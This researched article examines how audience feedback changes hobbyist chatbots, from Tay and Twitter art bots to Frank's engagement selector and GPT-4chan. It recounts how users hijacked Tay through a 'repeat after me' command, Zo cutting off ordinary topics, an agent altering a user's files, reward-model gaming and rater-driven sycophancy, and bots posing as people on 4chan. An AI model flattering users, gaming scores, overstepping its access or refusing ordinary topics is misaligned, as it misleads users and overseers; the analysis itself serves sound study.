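# How audience feedback shapes hobbyist chatbots, from Tay to self-editing agents

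## How an audience can change a chatbot

A hobbyist chatbot is a chat program that one person or a small group runs outside any company's formal testing and release process. Many of these bots run publicly on social networks, chat servers and sites where people talk to invented characters. Their operators can change them at any time. Audiences can also change them, though less directly, whenever the system lets a like, reply, rating or payment affect later output.

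A Twitter bot called the Laser Syriacum, built with an afternoon's worth of code, used audience feedback to choose what to post. It posted pictures instead of sentences, which makes the feedback loop easier to follow. As its maker explains in *The Laser Syriacum*, the program kept a list of tags and authors, each with a score. It drew a few entries at random, favouring those with high scores, and collected matching pictures from Flickr and Tumblr. It discarded the weak candidates, scored the rest on all their tags and posted the winner. It then tracked the post for a while, added points to the picture's tags for each retweet or favourite, and used the new scores in the next draw.

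The maker had started the list with tags like history and moss. Then fans of the video game Jet Set Radio found one drawing and retweeted it heavily. Few if any of them stuck around, but the bot went on posting fan art of the game. Another time, people retweeted an animated cat, and the bot gave points to the picture's tags, which were about astrology. It then posted a run of astrology pictures that even the people who liked the cat did not enjoy. Any bot that keeps a tally, whether or not it posts pictures, can go on catering to people who have left, and it can credit only the features it measures, even if people liked something else.

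### What a language model reads

Most chatbots now run on a language model, a program that takes text and gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because each pick involves chance, the same question can get different answers. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

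A base model has learned only to continue text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that turning one into a chatbot takes only software that alternates the user's text with the model's and a hidden opening passage that describes a character and perhaps gives some sample dialogue. The operator's standing instructions at the top of a conversation are now usually called the system prompt. Companies generally add fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training on a smaller set of texts or ratings.

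A model's context is all the text it reads when it writes the next word, and its context window is the most it can read at once. An audience's reaction can affect a single bot's later posts only by changing the text in that window, changing the model's weights, or influencing which of the model's drafts the software publishes.

### Where a reaction takes hold

An audience can change a chatbot fastest through text that the bot stores and reuses. If the software saves what people write and later quotes it or puts it back into the context window, one hostile message can appear in the next reply to somebody else. Microsoft's chatbot Tay made this danger famous in 2016, when Twitter users pushed it into posting racist messages. The operator can undo the damage by deleting the stored text, if they can find it. Accumulated scores are harder to clean because no single entry looks wrong. The Laser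 Syriacum's maker ended up keeping a hand-written list of tags that confused the bot.

An operator can also use audience reactions to choose among a model's drafts without changing the model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines best-of-n selection as drawing n replies, scoring each and keeping the top one. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist ran a Tumblr bot, Frank, that chose each post from about ten drafts, mainly with a predictor of likes and reblogs. Selection starts or stops affecting posts as soon as the operator switches it on or off. If the predictor is a reward model trained on past reactions, the audience's newer tastes affect selection only after the operator retrains it.

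Changes to the weights happen more slowly and last longer. The operator has to gather the posts that did well, fine-tune the model on them and deploy the new version, which takes hours at best and is usually done in occasional rounds. The change is spread across a great many numbers, so the operator cannot undo it by deleting a line of text. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights reverses it cleanly, but an operator who did not keep one can only train the model again, which may not remove the change.

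An agent (a bot that can use tools and act over many steps) can keep memory and personality files, where it writes notes about its users or itself to read back later. One example is SOUL.md, in the agent software OpenClaw. An edit takes effect the next time the agent reads the file, and anyone with access can reverse it in a text editor. In practice, changing what an agent has stored can be more complicated. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source agent projects and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. Two of the projects, pulse and GAIA, keep superseded facts alongside the current ones, and another, Leon, first marks a record as deleted and removes it permanently only after a retention period. Pulse also prompts its model to revise any record of itself, the user or the relationship that has not changed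 for 30 days, so the character may change even when nobody has given it a reason to. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat writes a diary about the times it did not message the user, but Feng and colleagues found no code that feeds the diary back to the model, so it has no effect on what the bot writes later.

An audience can also influence the operator, who reads the replies, watches the numbers, and can edit a prompt or undo the edit in a minute. One person interviewed by Feng and colleagues deleted much of her system prompt after her companion's messages called it too controlling, and another restricted her agent to read-only access after it altered files on her computer. Audiences can also give operators reasons to leave a character unchanged. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 fans of Neuro-sama, an animated AI streamer, and found that fans pay partly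 to steer the show as it happens, but that a consistent persona keeps them attached. The survey recruited through fan groups, and over half the respondents watched almost daily, so it cannot show what drove other viewers away.

Finally, an audience can change which characters people talk to without changing the characters themselves. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes how Character.AI users write and publish characters and remix one another's, and how the platform's search page highlights trending ones. If blunt characters lose users and flattering ones gain them, the typical conversation becomes more flattering even though every character's text stays the same. This can happen as quickly as the rankings update. No single character's author can reverse it, but the platform could by changing how it ranks characters.

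### Echo, role-play or a changed character

If someone posts a screenshot of a friendly bot praising a dictator, readers can't tell from it whether the bot was echoing that one user, was playing a part the user asked for, or had changed character for everyone.

Echoing comes from the way context works. The operator's description of the character is short, and Shanahan and colleagues point out that the conversation extends or overwrites it as it goes on. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked this drift inside models over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per subject. The models moved only slightly away from their usual assistant character in coding and writing, but much further in therapy-style conversations and philosophical ones about AI self-awareness, even without any deliberate attempt to break the rules. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one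 proposed reason, which is that the system prompt loses influence as the text after it grows.

To test for an echo, a user can ask the same question in a new conversation, from an account the bot has no memory of. If the praise disappears, it came from the first conversation or from that user's stored history. The new conversation has to start empty, because *ContextEcho* (2026) found that compressing a long coding session did not reliably reset the model's persona. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that when a bot keeps memories, users are partly responding to a version of it that their own earlier messages helped to create. Starting a new conversation on the same account would not remove that influence.

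For role-play, the thing to look for is the request. Take it out of the transcript, keep the rest and run the last turn again; if the bot now answers in its ordinary manner, it had been playing a part. Regenerating the reply several times helps too. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of Twenty Questions: ask a chatbot to reveal the object it was "thinking of", regenerate the answer, and it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. It had never settled on one. A single startling confession from a bot deserves the same treatment before anyone takes it for the bot's character. (A persona that the operator writes for every conversation is another matter. That is the bot's character, in the sense of a stable pattern across conversations.)

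Giving a chatbot's old and new versions the same prompts, each in an empty conversation, should reveal whether its character has changed for everyone. Replies vary by chance, so the comparison needs many pairs. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) treats the comparison as a series of bets. A scoring program rates each reply between 0 and 1 for a trait such as toxicity. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1 and wagers, batch after batch, that the two versions' scores differ. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a stake of 20 counts as a detection. The researchers tried the test on models whose safety training they had deliberately removed. It detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and often needed only hundreds of prompts when the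 change was larger. Cruder measures can also work. *You've Changed* (2025) told models apart by features such as word counts and the share of long words.

Usually nobody has kept the old version of a hobbyist bot. Only an archive of public posts survives, and the prompts in it are not fixed. If a bot's replies grew ruder in March, ruder people may have been writing to it. Even a sound before-and-after test doesn't identify the cause of a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression and edits to the system prompt among the changes a deployed model can undergo, and an operator who rents a model may not hear about all of them. A model can also drift without an audience. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model chatting with itself drifted significantly within eight rounds. To attribute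 a change to the audience, one needs both the test result and a record of what the operator and the supplier changed, and when.

### What selection does to a trait

Small preferences can have large effects, which are easy to calculate for two of the channels. Suppose a bot writes ten drafts per post, of which 20% on average are provocative, and its scorer always ranks a provocative draft above a tame one. A tame post appears only if all ten drafts are tame, so the provocative share of posts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. In general, the share is 1 − (1 − p)^n for a trait with share p among n drafts. Beirami and colleagues work through the case where p is one half. The model has not changed, and 80% of its drafts are still tame. Selection cannot add a trait that never appears in the drafts, however much the audience would like it.

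Real bots should come in below 89%. The figure assumes a scorer that never errs, and drafts that are independent of one another. Drafts on the same subject tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, where a fifth of subjects always produce provocative drafts and the others never do, picking the best of ten leaves the share at 20%. (An operator who forces the ten drafts to differ could push it above 89%, so the figure is a ceiling only for drafts that are independent or alike.)

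Retraining makes the effect compound. If a bot posts the better of two drafts and is then trained until its new drafts exactly match its old posts, a trait that starts at 5% grows to about 10%, 19%, 34% and 56% over four rounds. A single choice among 16 drafts would also give 56%, but retraining changes the drafts themselves, so switching the scorer off no longer reverses the increase. The first column below shows this case, and each of the others relaxes one assumption.

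| Round | Scorer always prefers the trait | Scorer prefers it 3 times in 4 | Always prefers it, but 90% of training text is the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 11% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 34% | 16% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 56% | 22% | 5.6% |

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory behind the table. It shows that choosing among K candidates can multiply any output's share by at most K per round, so choosing between two drafts can at most double a trait's share. It also proves that a model trained only on chosen outputs, round after round, converges on whatever scored highest and loses its variety.

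In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures that simulated users chose from its output, and let the users' taste shift towards what the model showed them. The generator made ten classes of picture. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, these rose from about 10% of output to over 95% in 20 rounds; when they initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. All ten classes stayed near their starting shares when 90% of each round's training pictures came from the original collection. The simulated users chose far more consistently than a crowd on a social network does, so a hobbyist's bot should not change as quickly. Outside data probably still protects such a bot, but only within limits. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), where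 hostile users did some of the choosing, a limited amount of real data did not stop the model from drifting.

### Who counts as a hobbyist operator

Someone who earns a living from a chatbot can still count as a hobbyist. Vedal, the pseudonymous programmer behind Neuro-sama, said in 2023 that running it had become his full-time job, but he counts because he can change the bot without anyone else's approval. A start-up stops counting once someone other than the person making a change has to test or approve it before the public sees it. Two founders who push edits straight to a live bot still count as hobbyists, even if they have registered a company. Hobbyists don't need technical skill either. Six of the ten people whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had no programming experience before they started. Their companion bots are also unusual because each has only one user, so a bot that lastingly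 echoes that user has changed for its whole audience.

The hardest case is a character that someone writes on a company's platform, often for strangers to talk to. The creator controls the character's description, and the company controls the model, the filters and the rankings. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI, found no clear consensus on whether the platform, the character's creator or the user is responsible for unwanted output. For tracing feedback, it makes sense to treat the creator as a hobbyist operator of the character's text, and the company as the operator of everything else.

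## Tay and the Twitter botmakers, 2016

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The company's research and Bing search teams gave it the slang and emoji of a 19-year-old American, with help from improvisational comedians. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research arm, wrote in an apology two days later that the company had wanted to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States (Microsoft, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, 2016). Its chatbot XiaoIce already had some 40 million users in China, and the company wondered whether something similar would appeal to a very different culture. The launch pitch promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Ingram, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, 2016).

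Tay posted about 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). The early ones were banter and lame jokes. Within hours, Tay also posted tweets that denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer who was already a frequent target of online abuse. Microsoft took Tay offline that night and deleted many of the tweets. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Microsoft switched the bot on again a week later and quickly switched it off.

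In the apology, Lee wrote that his team had done "a lot of filtering", studied users and stress-tested the bot, but had still made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He blamed a coordinated group that had exploited a vulnerability, and he accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) noted that he did not say what the vulnerability was. A day earlier, the company had instead explained that Tay was a machine-learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Tay's character changed that day if it learned from its users, but if they exploited a function, they may only have posted through its account.

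### Tweets that users dictated

Anyone could make Tay post a message word for word by typing "repeat after me," waiting for Tay to agree, and then sending the message. Davi Ottenheimer's *Repeat After Me*, published on flyingpenguin, explains that the trick fooled so many people because users took screenshots of only the last step, which made the text look like Tay's own opinion. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows one user trying to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then started the repeating game and supplied the remark, which Tay posted.

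On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, worked out the timing from posts on the message board 4chan. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00 on launch day. Its readers baited the bot more or less at random for nearly six hours, but Thomas judged that this did not poison it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the command by chance, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. Thomas first wrote that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come back in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim when he searched for examples and found none.

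The Verge searched through Tay's tweets and concluded in *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. Ottenheimer says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was almost always behind the objectionable ones. But the sample he published was small and, as he says, not random, and neither he nor The Verge gave a count of the copied tweets.

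It is also unclear why the function was there. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that Microsoft had left in some rules from ALICE, a free chatbot program that matches a user's phrase to a scripted reply. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because in the file he found, "repeat after me" triggers a refusal to play word games, and only "repeat this" returns the user's words.

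### Tweets that Tay composed

Some of Tay's offensive tweets contained nothing that a user had dictated. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that Tay answered "It was made up" when asked whether the Holocaust happened. The Verge found tweets that called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and another that read "i love feminism now", all within 15 hours. These tweets look more like fragments of text from many people who disagreed with one another than the result of users pushing Tay toward one point of view, which should have moved its tweets in one direction.

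The scraps could have come from that day's users, or from text Microsoft had collected before the launch. In *TayAndYou*, the programmer Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity, argued for the second source. He found that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and wrote that most of the replies that drew attention were almost exact repeats of old posts. He thought it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing after its release. He showed only the one match, though, so readers have to take his word for the rest.

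Microsoft also supplied some of Tay's words. When users pressed Tay to support Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming, it began replying in nearly identical words that Gamergate was bad and all genders were equal. The Washington Post suspected that staff had stepped in, while Thomas thought the replies came from a built-in rule.

### Did users teach Tay racism?

The popular account is that Tay learned from trolls. IEEE Spectrum states that Tay "internalized" some of what they taught it and repeated it unprompted, but its example is the Gervais tweet, which nobody has traced to a troll. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes Tay's main database as one that grew with every conversation. O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, so this may be right, but the paper includes no logs to show that Tay reused the new material.

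In 2014, the hobbyist Anthony Garvan released Bot or Not?, a game in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or with a program that reused phrases from earlier chats. The game went viral on Reddit. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* recounts that when Garvan later tested it by typing "Hi!", the bot answered with a racial slur. He then found that a handful of people had spammed it with racist messages. His greeting contained nothing for the bot to echo, so those few people's messages had changed the bot for everybody.

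Nobody has published a comparable exchange for Tay. It would have to show users introducing a phrase that day and Tay later tweeting it, unprompted, at a stranger. Microsoft had logs that could show this but never disclosed them. It also never named the flaw, described the training text beyond "public data", or explained whether, and how quickly, users' messages affected replies to other people.

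On the public evidence, a missing safeguard explains most of the worst tweets better than learning does. Tay may well have learned something too, since Microsoft's first statement blamed learning, but no outsider can tell how much. (Nor does the safeguard explanation excuse the people who typed the slurs.)

### How hobbyists ran their bots

Independent botmakers had been dealing with this problem for years. Darius Kazemi, who made dozens of Twitter bots, kept copying a file of forbidden words from one to the next, then turned it into a free package called wordfilter. Kazemi (2013) gives his rule of thumb in *New npm package for bot-makers*, which is that his bots should not say anything he would not say himself. The list therefore blocks racist, sexist and ableist terms but allows ordinary swearing. The bot's code passes each draft to the filter, which checks it for forbidden strings, even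 inside longer words. If the filter finds one, the bot can discard the draft and write another.

Rob Dubbin relied more on his own attention. His bot Olivia Taters, which first tweeted in November 2013, searched for other people's tweets containing adverbs such as "literally" and built its own from them, according to International Business Times' *Twitter Suspends Beloved Teenage Bot 'Olivia'*. Its raw material was therefore as unruly as Tay's. Vice's *The User Experience Researcher Who Was Fooled by a Twitter Bot* reports that it sounded enough like a teenager for one researcher to take it for a real person for about a month. Dubbin made it reply only to its followers, kept adjusting its filters as tweets got past them, and deleted by hand anything offensive that it still posted. He told the journalist Sarah Jeong, in an interview that Boing Boing excerpted, that this "takes effort and policing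 at a small scale".

Deleting offensive tweets after they were posted could not have worked for Tay, which posted about 100 tweets a minute. Someone reading one every three seconds would have seen a fifth of them. If one tweet in a thousand were offensive, Tay would have posted about six offensive tweets an hour, scattered among 6,000. A bot with the same error rate that posts once an hour would produce one every six weeks, and its operator can easily read everything it posts. Deletion also comes too late for a reply, because the recipient may already have read it, and a troll who provoked it will have a screenshot.

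Kazemi also suggested that Microsoft "run a million iterations of it one day", read as many as possible and design out whatever looks bad (quoted in Rosenberg, 2016, *What does it mean to build bots ethically?*). Reading even a small share of these would help. If one reply in a thousand is offensive, somebody who reads 3,000 has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the replies depend on what the testers type, and a million questions about music would not have turned up the repeating function.

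Many botmakers avoided the problem by limiting how much the audience could influence their bots. Kazemi told Jeong that most of his bots did not interact with people directly, and that he took care to make them seem "as inhuman and alien as possible". He thought that if such a bot said something terrible, it would hurt less than the same words from something that seemed human. Allison Parrish's @everyword tweeted the words of the English language one after another for seven years. It attracted over 100,000 followers, who could retweet a word but could not change which one came next.

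When something went wrong, these botmakers generally held the maker responsible. Higgins said in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard* that "My bot is not me", but "it's something that I'm responsible for". He had dropped a plan for a bot based on old popular songs because much of the sheet music was extremely racist. Many people on Twitter instead saw Tay as a victim, an innocent program that bad people had corrupted. This was one of the two main themes Neff and Nagy found in the 1,000 tweets they collected about Tay.

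Some botmakers doubted that an operator could prevent this kind of abuse. Alex Champandard, who ran a painting bot called DeepForger, told Popular Science in *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that most bots that reply to people were open to such attacks, and that no finite list of banned words would protect them. An operator could allow only approved replies, he said, but that would remove the randomness that makes a bot interesting. *Ethical bot-making*, a set of guidelines from the same community, implies that this difficulty is no defence, because a maker can decide not to build a bot that cannot do what they want without hurting people.

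### The trouble with word lists

After Tay, Twitter botmakers could hardly believe that Microsoft had apparently not used a word list. (BuzzFeed News' sources at the company said there were some filters for vulgarity.) Schlesinger and colleagues accept that lists like Kazemi's Wordfilter catch slurs, but object to what else they remove. Wordfilter rejects any text containing "Pakistan", because the name begins with a slur for people from there. "Pakistan isn't just a word, it's an entire country", they write, and a bot that can never mention it makes the country and its diaspora invisible. They add that racism is not confined to particular words, so deleting those words does not get rid of it. They would rather collect many kinds of conversation about race and train chatbots to handle the subject well.

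Kazemi knowingly accepted that the filter would block innocent words such as "Pakistan" and "homogenous". People keep coining new insults by joining an old slur to another word, and he could not keep up with them all. Matching parts of words catches compounds he has never seen.

How much harm this does depends on the bot. If a joke bot discards a draft about Pakistan and posts one about Norway, its readers miss one joke, though over the years they may never see Pakistan mentioned. A chatbot with the same filter can't say "Pakistan" to a user who has just said she grew up there. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to bots that hold conversations, which most of Kazemi's did not. Microsoft's next attempt, Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019, had the same weakness on a larger scale. It shut down conversations about politics and religion, and if the user persisted, it left with a line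 such as "im better than u bye".

A word list would have stopped many of the dictated tweets, since they contained slurs. It would have let "It was made up" through, because that reply is offensive only as an answer to the question. Parrish argued more generally, in a roundtable on Autostraddle in April 2016, that harm depends on intention and context, and that a program has little to go on except the words themselves. She concluded that nobody could release a bot as open-ended as Tay and then leave it alone.

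### Slow and friendly influence

The lesson that most people drew from Tay was about attackers. Quinn wrote that designers who do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people have failed. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond, in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*, went through the fixes then in circulation, such as banning certain terms, limiting what the bot could learn from any single user and having a person moderate its posts. He wanted to add the ability to recognise when somebody was messing with it. These are sensible defences against a troll. (Platforms later wrote rules of their own for bots.)

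A troll can also influence a chatbot long after leaving. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer called bitshepard, whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it. Judging by the logs, one vitriolic user was responsible. He left the bot's memory intact to see whether the racism would fade as it picked up more words from other people. After a few months the bot was much less racist, but it still occasionally said something racist.

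The people who influence a bot may also be its fans. Kazemi's Two Headlines took a headline from Google News and swapped in the subject of another, which produced lines like "The Pope bestows sainthood on Microsoft". Because its source was professional news, he thought it barely needed a filter. Then he noticed that a minority of its fans especially enjoyed headlines such as "Bruce Willis looks stunning in her red carpet dress". Nobody was attacking the bot, and these headlines contained no slurs for wordfilter to find, but Kazemi considered the joke transphobic. He added a check that estimated the likely gender of each first name, and the bot discarded any swap between a man and a woman. Parrish told him that she could not have been in the bot's audience without this change.

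Two Headlines did not choose its jokes by their popularity. If it had counted retweets, as the Laser Syriacum did, those fans could have got more of the same joke simply by sharing it. Kazemi wrote the check because of his own taste, and an operator who found the joke funny would have had no reason to write it.

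## Hobby bots that posted what readers liked, 2016 to 2023

The Laser Syriacum counted retweets because its maker wanted followers' reactions to give it a personality. The maker's undated account of the bot places its release in early September. In *Bots I've Made*, the maker recalls being most active as a botmaker around 2016 to 2017, so the bot probably appeared in the autumn of one of those years.

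The inspiration was Archillect, a bot by Murat Pak that reposts cyberpunk and industrial images, many of them monochrome. The maker, polm, wanted something similar with crumbling castles, mossy forests and dusty libraries, and later published a version of the code, *ShowMeMore*, which explains the scoring. Each picture comes with labels, mainly its tags and its author, and the program scores these labels without examining the picture itself. A like counts as a vote for the picture's labels, a retweet counts as several likes, and the program divides the points equally among the labels. It tracks each label's total points and its average per post it has appeared in. The program uses the averages when it draws labels at random to search for candidate pictures, and the totals when it ranks the candidates.

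These rules help to explain how fans could go on influencing the bot after they had left. Suppose one viral post earns a tag 60 points, and nobody likes any later post with that tag. The tag's average falls to 30 after the second post, 20 after the third and 5 after the twelfth, so the program searches for it less and less. Its total stays at 60 for good. A tag that reliably earns 5 points a post needs twelve posts to draw level. (The maker kept adjusting the rules, so the bot's first weeks may have worked somewhat differently.)

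### Freemasons and retro games

For several weeks the bot also posted the tag it had used to find each picture. As the maker expected, this attracted attention, but only for some tags. In *The Laser Syriacum*, the maker describes "a benign invasion of freemasons" during this period, after which the bot kept favouring pictures of the occult in general. The freemasons presumably found the bot through the tags. If so, its posts had helped determine who would vote on the next ones.

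One drawing attracted the Jet Set Radio fans. The bot had found it under the tag "Sega", and the game's composer retweeted it. It was still the bot's most popular post when the maker wrote about the project. After those fans left, the bot posted about all kinds of retro games, probably because the drawing's more general tags had also earned points. The maker hadn't planned this but rather liked the variety it added to the timeline.

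Some of a bot's lasting habits may have little to do with its audience. People label black-and-white photographs "bw", "b&w", "monochrome" and several other things. If a picture with six such tags and four others, including "castle", earns ten points, each tag gets one. Another monochrome picture with the same six tags then scores six, while a colour picture of a castle scores one, even if readers liked the first picture for its castle. Archillect's maker thinks this at least partly explains why the bot so rarely posts colour.

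The operator could send the bot private messages to give a tag some starting points, tell the program to stop searching for a tag, or ban a blog. The maker advised anyone setting up a copy to keep the account private at first, let it post ten or twenty pictures, and favourite the good ones. A star emoji in a reply from any account the bot followed counted as an extra like. The operator's votes therefore went into the same points system as the public's, and the operator could vote before the public saw the account.

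### Frank and its engagement predictor

Frank (nostalgebraist-autoresponder) applied the idea to text. To amuse himself and his friends, nostalgebraist fine-tuned a language model on his own Tumblr blog so that it would write like him. The name Frank was short for Francis Owen, and it stuck because of the bot's early answers when people asked its name.

He changed the underlying model whenever a better one came out. He started with the second-largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and switched to the largest once OpenAI released it. An intermediate version, which he published as *nostalgebraist-autoresponder-2_7b* (2021), used GPT-Neo, a free model with 2.7 billion weights. In its final months Frank ran on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023. The early posts resembled his on the surface and used names and ideas from his writing, usually to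 no sensible purpose, but the last ones made far more sense.

Several classifiers scored the ten or so drafts for each post. The most important one predicted whether a draft would get a lot of likes and reblogs (Tumblr's equivalent of retweets) compared with a rolling average of posts from around the same time. By this measure, a post with 40 likes and reblogs did well if the posts around it averaged 20, but not if they averaged 80. Frank's audience was growing, so raw counts in the training data could have risen even if the writing hadn't improved.

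*on learning to summarize*, which nostalgebraist wrote in September 2020 while the bot was running, describes how this predictor worked. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into a new set of numbers. His predictor was a small add-on that used the numbers from two of the model's 42 layers. He trained only the add-on and left the main model's weights unchanged. He was surprised that layers near the middle worked far better than late ones. Reusing the model also saved memory, since he didn't have to load a second large model to evaluate the first one's output.

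### Why Frank did not flatter people

Nostalgebraist says that selection often made Frank very funny. He says it did not make the bot sycophantic and "if anything, it did the opposite". By contrast, companies that trained chatbots on users' ratings later found that the ratings could reward flattery. Nostalgebraist doesn't explain the difference, but two features of Frank's design probably do.

The predictor counted attention of any kind. Someone who reblogged a post because it was appalling added as much to its score as someone who loved it. A bland, agreeable reply might score badly even if it offended nobody.

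The other is who rated the answers. If Frank answered a reader's question and 50 people liked or reblogged the answer, the asker was at most one of the 50. Telling her that her poem was wonderful might please her, but it would give other readers little reason to share the exchange. An absurd or rude answer might give them one. When a chatbot's only rater is the person it is talking to, a compliment can score well even if it would bore everyone else.

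A rival explanation is that Frank's models weren't inclined to flatter in the first place. In August 2023 nostalgebraist reported that OpenAI's base models were not sycophantic at any size, contrary to his reading of an earlier Anthropic paper. The test used multiple-choice questions in which one answer agreed with the user. When nostalgebraist reran it with a different prompt, two base models gave that answer average probabilities of about 57% and 53%. Some models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions or please human raters were sycophantic.

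I would expect this to explain only part of Frank's behaviour.

If Frank's models resembled OpenAI's, roughly half its drafts would have agreed with the person asking, and nearly every pool of ten would have included at least one that agreed. A predictor that favoured agreement could easily have picked it. So the base model may explain why Frank didn't start out as a flatterer, but not why selection didn't turn it into one. The comparison is loose, because Frank ran on other models trained on a great deal of Tumblr text, and agreeing on a multiple-choice question is only one kind of flattery.

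Choosing among ten drafts also limits how far a bot can exploit its predictor's mistakes. In his 2020 post, nostalgebraist was amused by an example from OpenAI's work on summaries. When the company trained a model to score well with a reward model, without the usual penalty for straying from ordinary text, its summaries kept ending in the same rude phrase. Frank's selector could have overrated a phrase in a similar way, but a phrase that almost never appeared in the drafts would have stayed rare in the posts.

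Selection didn't give Frank a consistent identity. The bot contradicted itself wildly from post to post about its own traits, and nostalgebraist thought its only real character was that of an entertaining Tumblr joker. One would expect this from a system that predicted each post's popularity, since a funny draft could be chosen even if it contradicted last week's funny post.

### How popularity changed the operator's aim

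Readers also changed Frank more slowly, by influencing nostalgebraist himself. As the bot became popular, his main aim shifted from simulating himself for his friends to entertaining Tumblr users in general. He decided this required training text from other people's blogs, and collected more and more until his own blog was "just a pinch of salt in an ocean". The bot's voice became less like his and more like a generic Tumblr post, even when the software prompted the model to write under his username.

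Popularity was only one of the causes. His own investigations had also convinced him that he needed more data, and many people in the field then believed that more text was always better, whatever its source. He suspects that a stronger base model would have kept his voice distinct in the same mixture. In the last few rounds of fine-tuning, he went back to finishing with an extra pass over his blog alone, which he thought made the bot sound much more like him again.

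Switching off the engagement predictor would not have done that, because by then the drafts themselves had become generic. This could have happened even if no reader preferred a generic voice. People liked the bot, its maker wanted to please more of them, and the data he chose for that purpose had the side effect of removing his voice.

Nearly all of this relies on nostalgebraist's recollections, much of it on a comment he wrote after Frank had closed. He is the best source on his own aims and a good one on the design. His 2020 post confirms that he was already using a selector trained to predict "a kind of 'human preference data'". The two accounts differ in small ways. He describes the selector as having two extra processing blocks in the post but one in the comment, where he warns that he is working from memory. He may have changed the design in between.

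His evidence for what selection did to the posts is weaker. He describes no comparison with the selector switched off, and he calls the funny examples he links to cherry-picked. The models also improved enormously over the bot's life, which could have made the jokes better without any help from readers. He gives no measurements to support his impression about sycophancy. Researchers could still test the claim about humour, at least for one period. They could use the weights he published in May 2021 to generate posts without selection, then ask readers to compare these blind with Frank's posts from around that time.

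### GPT-4chan, a bot trained on an archive

A bot can learn to write like a community without learning what the community likes. The Gradient (2022) gives a detailed account of one example, GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, revealed in a video on 3 June 2022. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model, on an archive of posts from 2016 to 2019 on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) puts the archive at over 134 million posts. The model learned to write what people on /pol/ typically wrote, but unlike Frank, it had no predictor to pick out the drafts that readers would react to.

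Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on /pol/ as if they were people. They made more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 in one 24-hour period, or about ten a minute. The volume helped expose them. Vee recounts that users, who were also looking for federal agents, realized after a few days that they were dealing with bots, and that Kilcher then made some adjustments and set the bots posting again. The audience therefore had some effect on the bots through their operator, although the system took in no likes or ratings.

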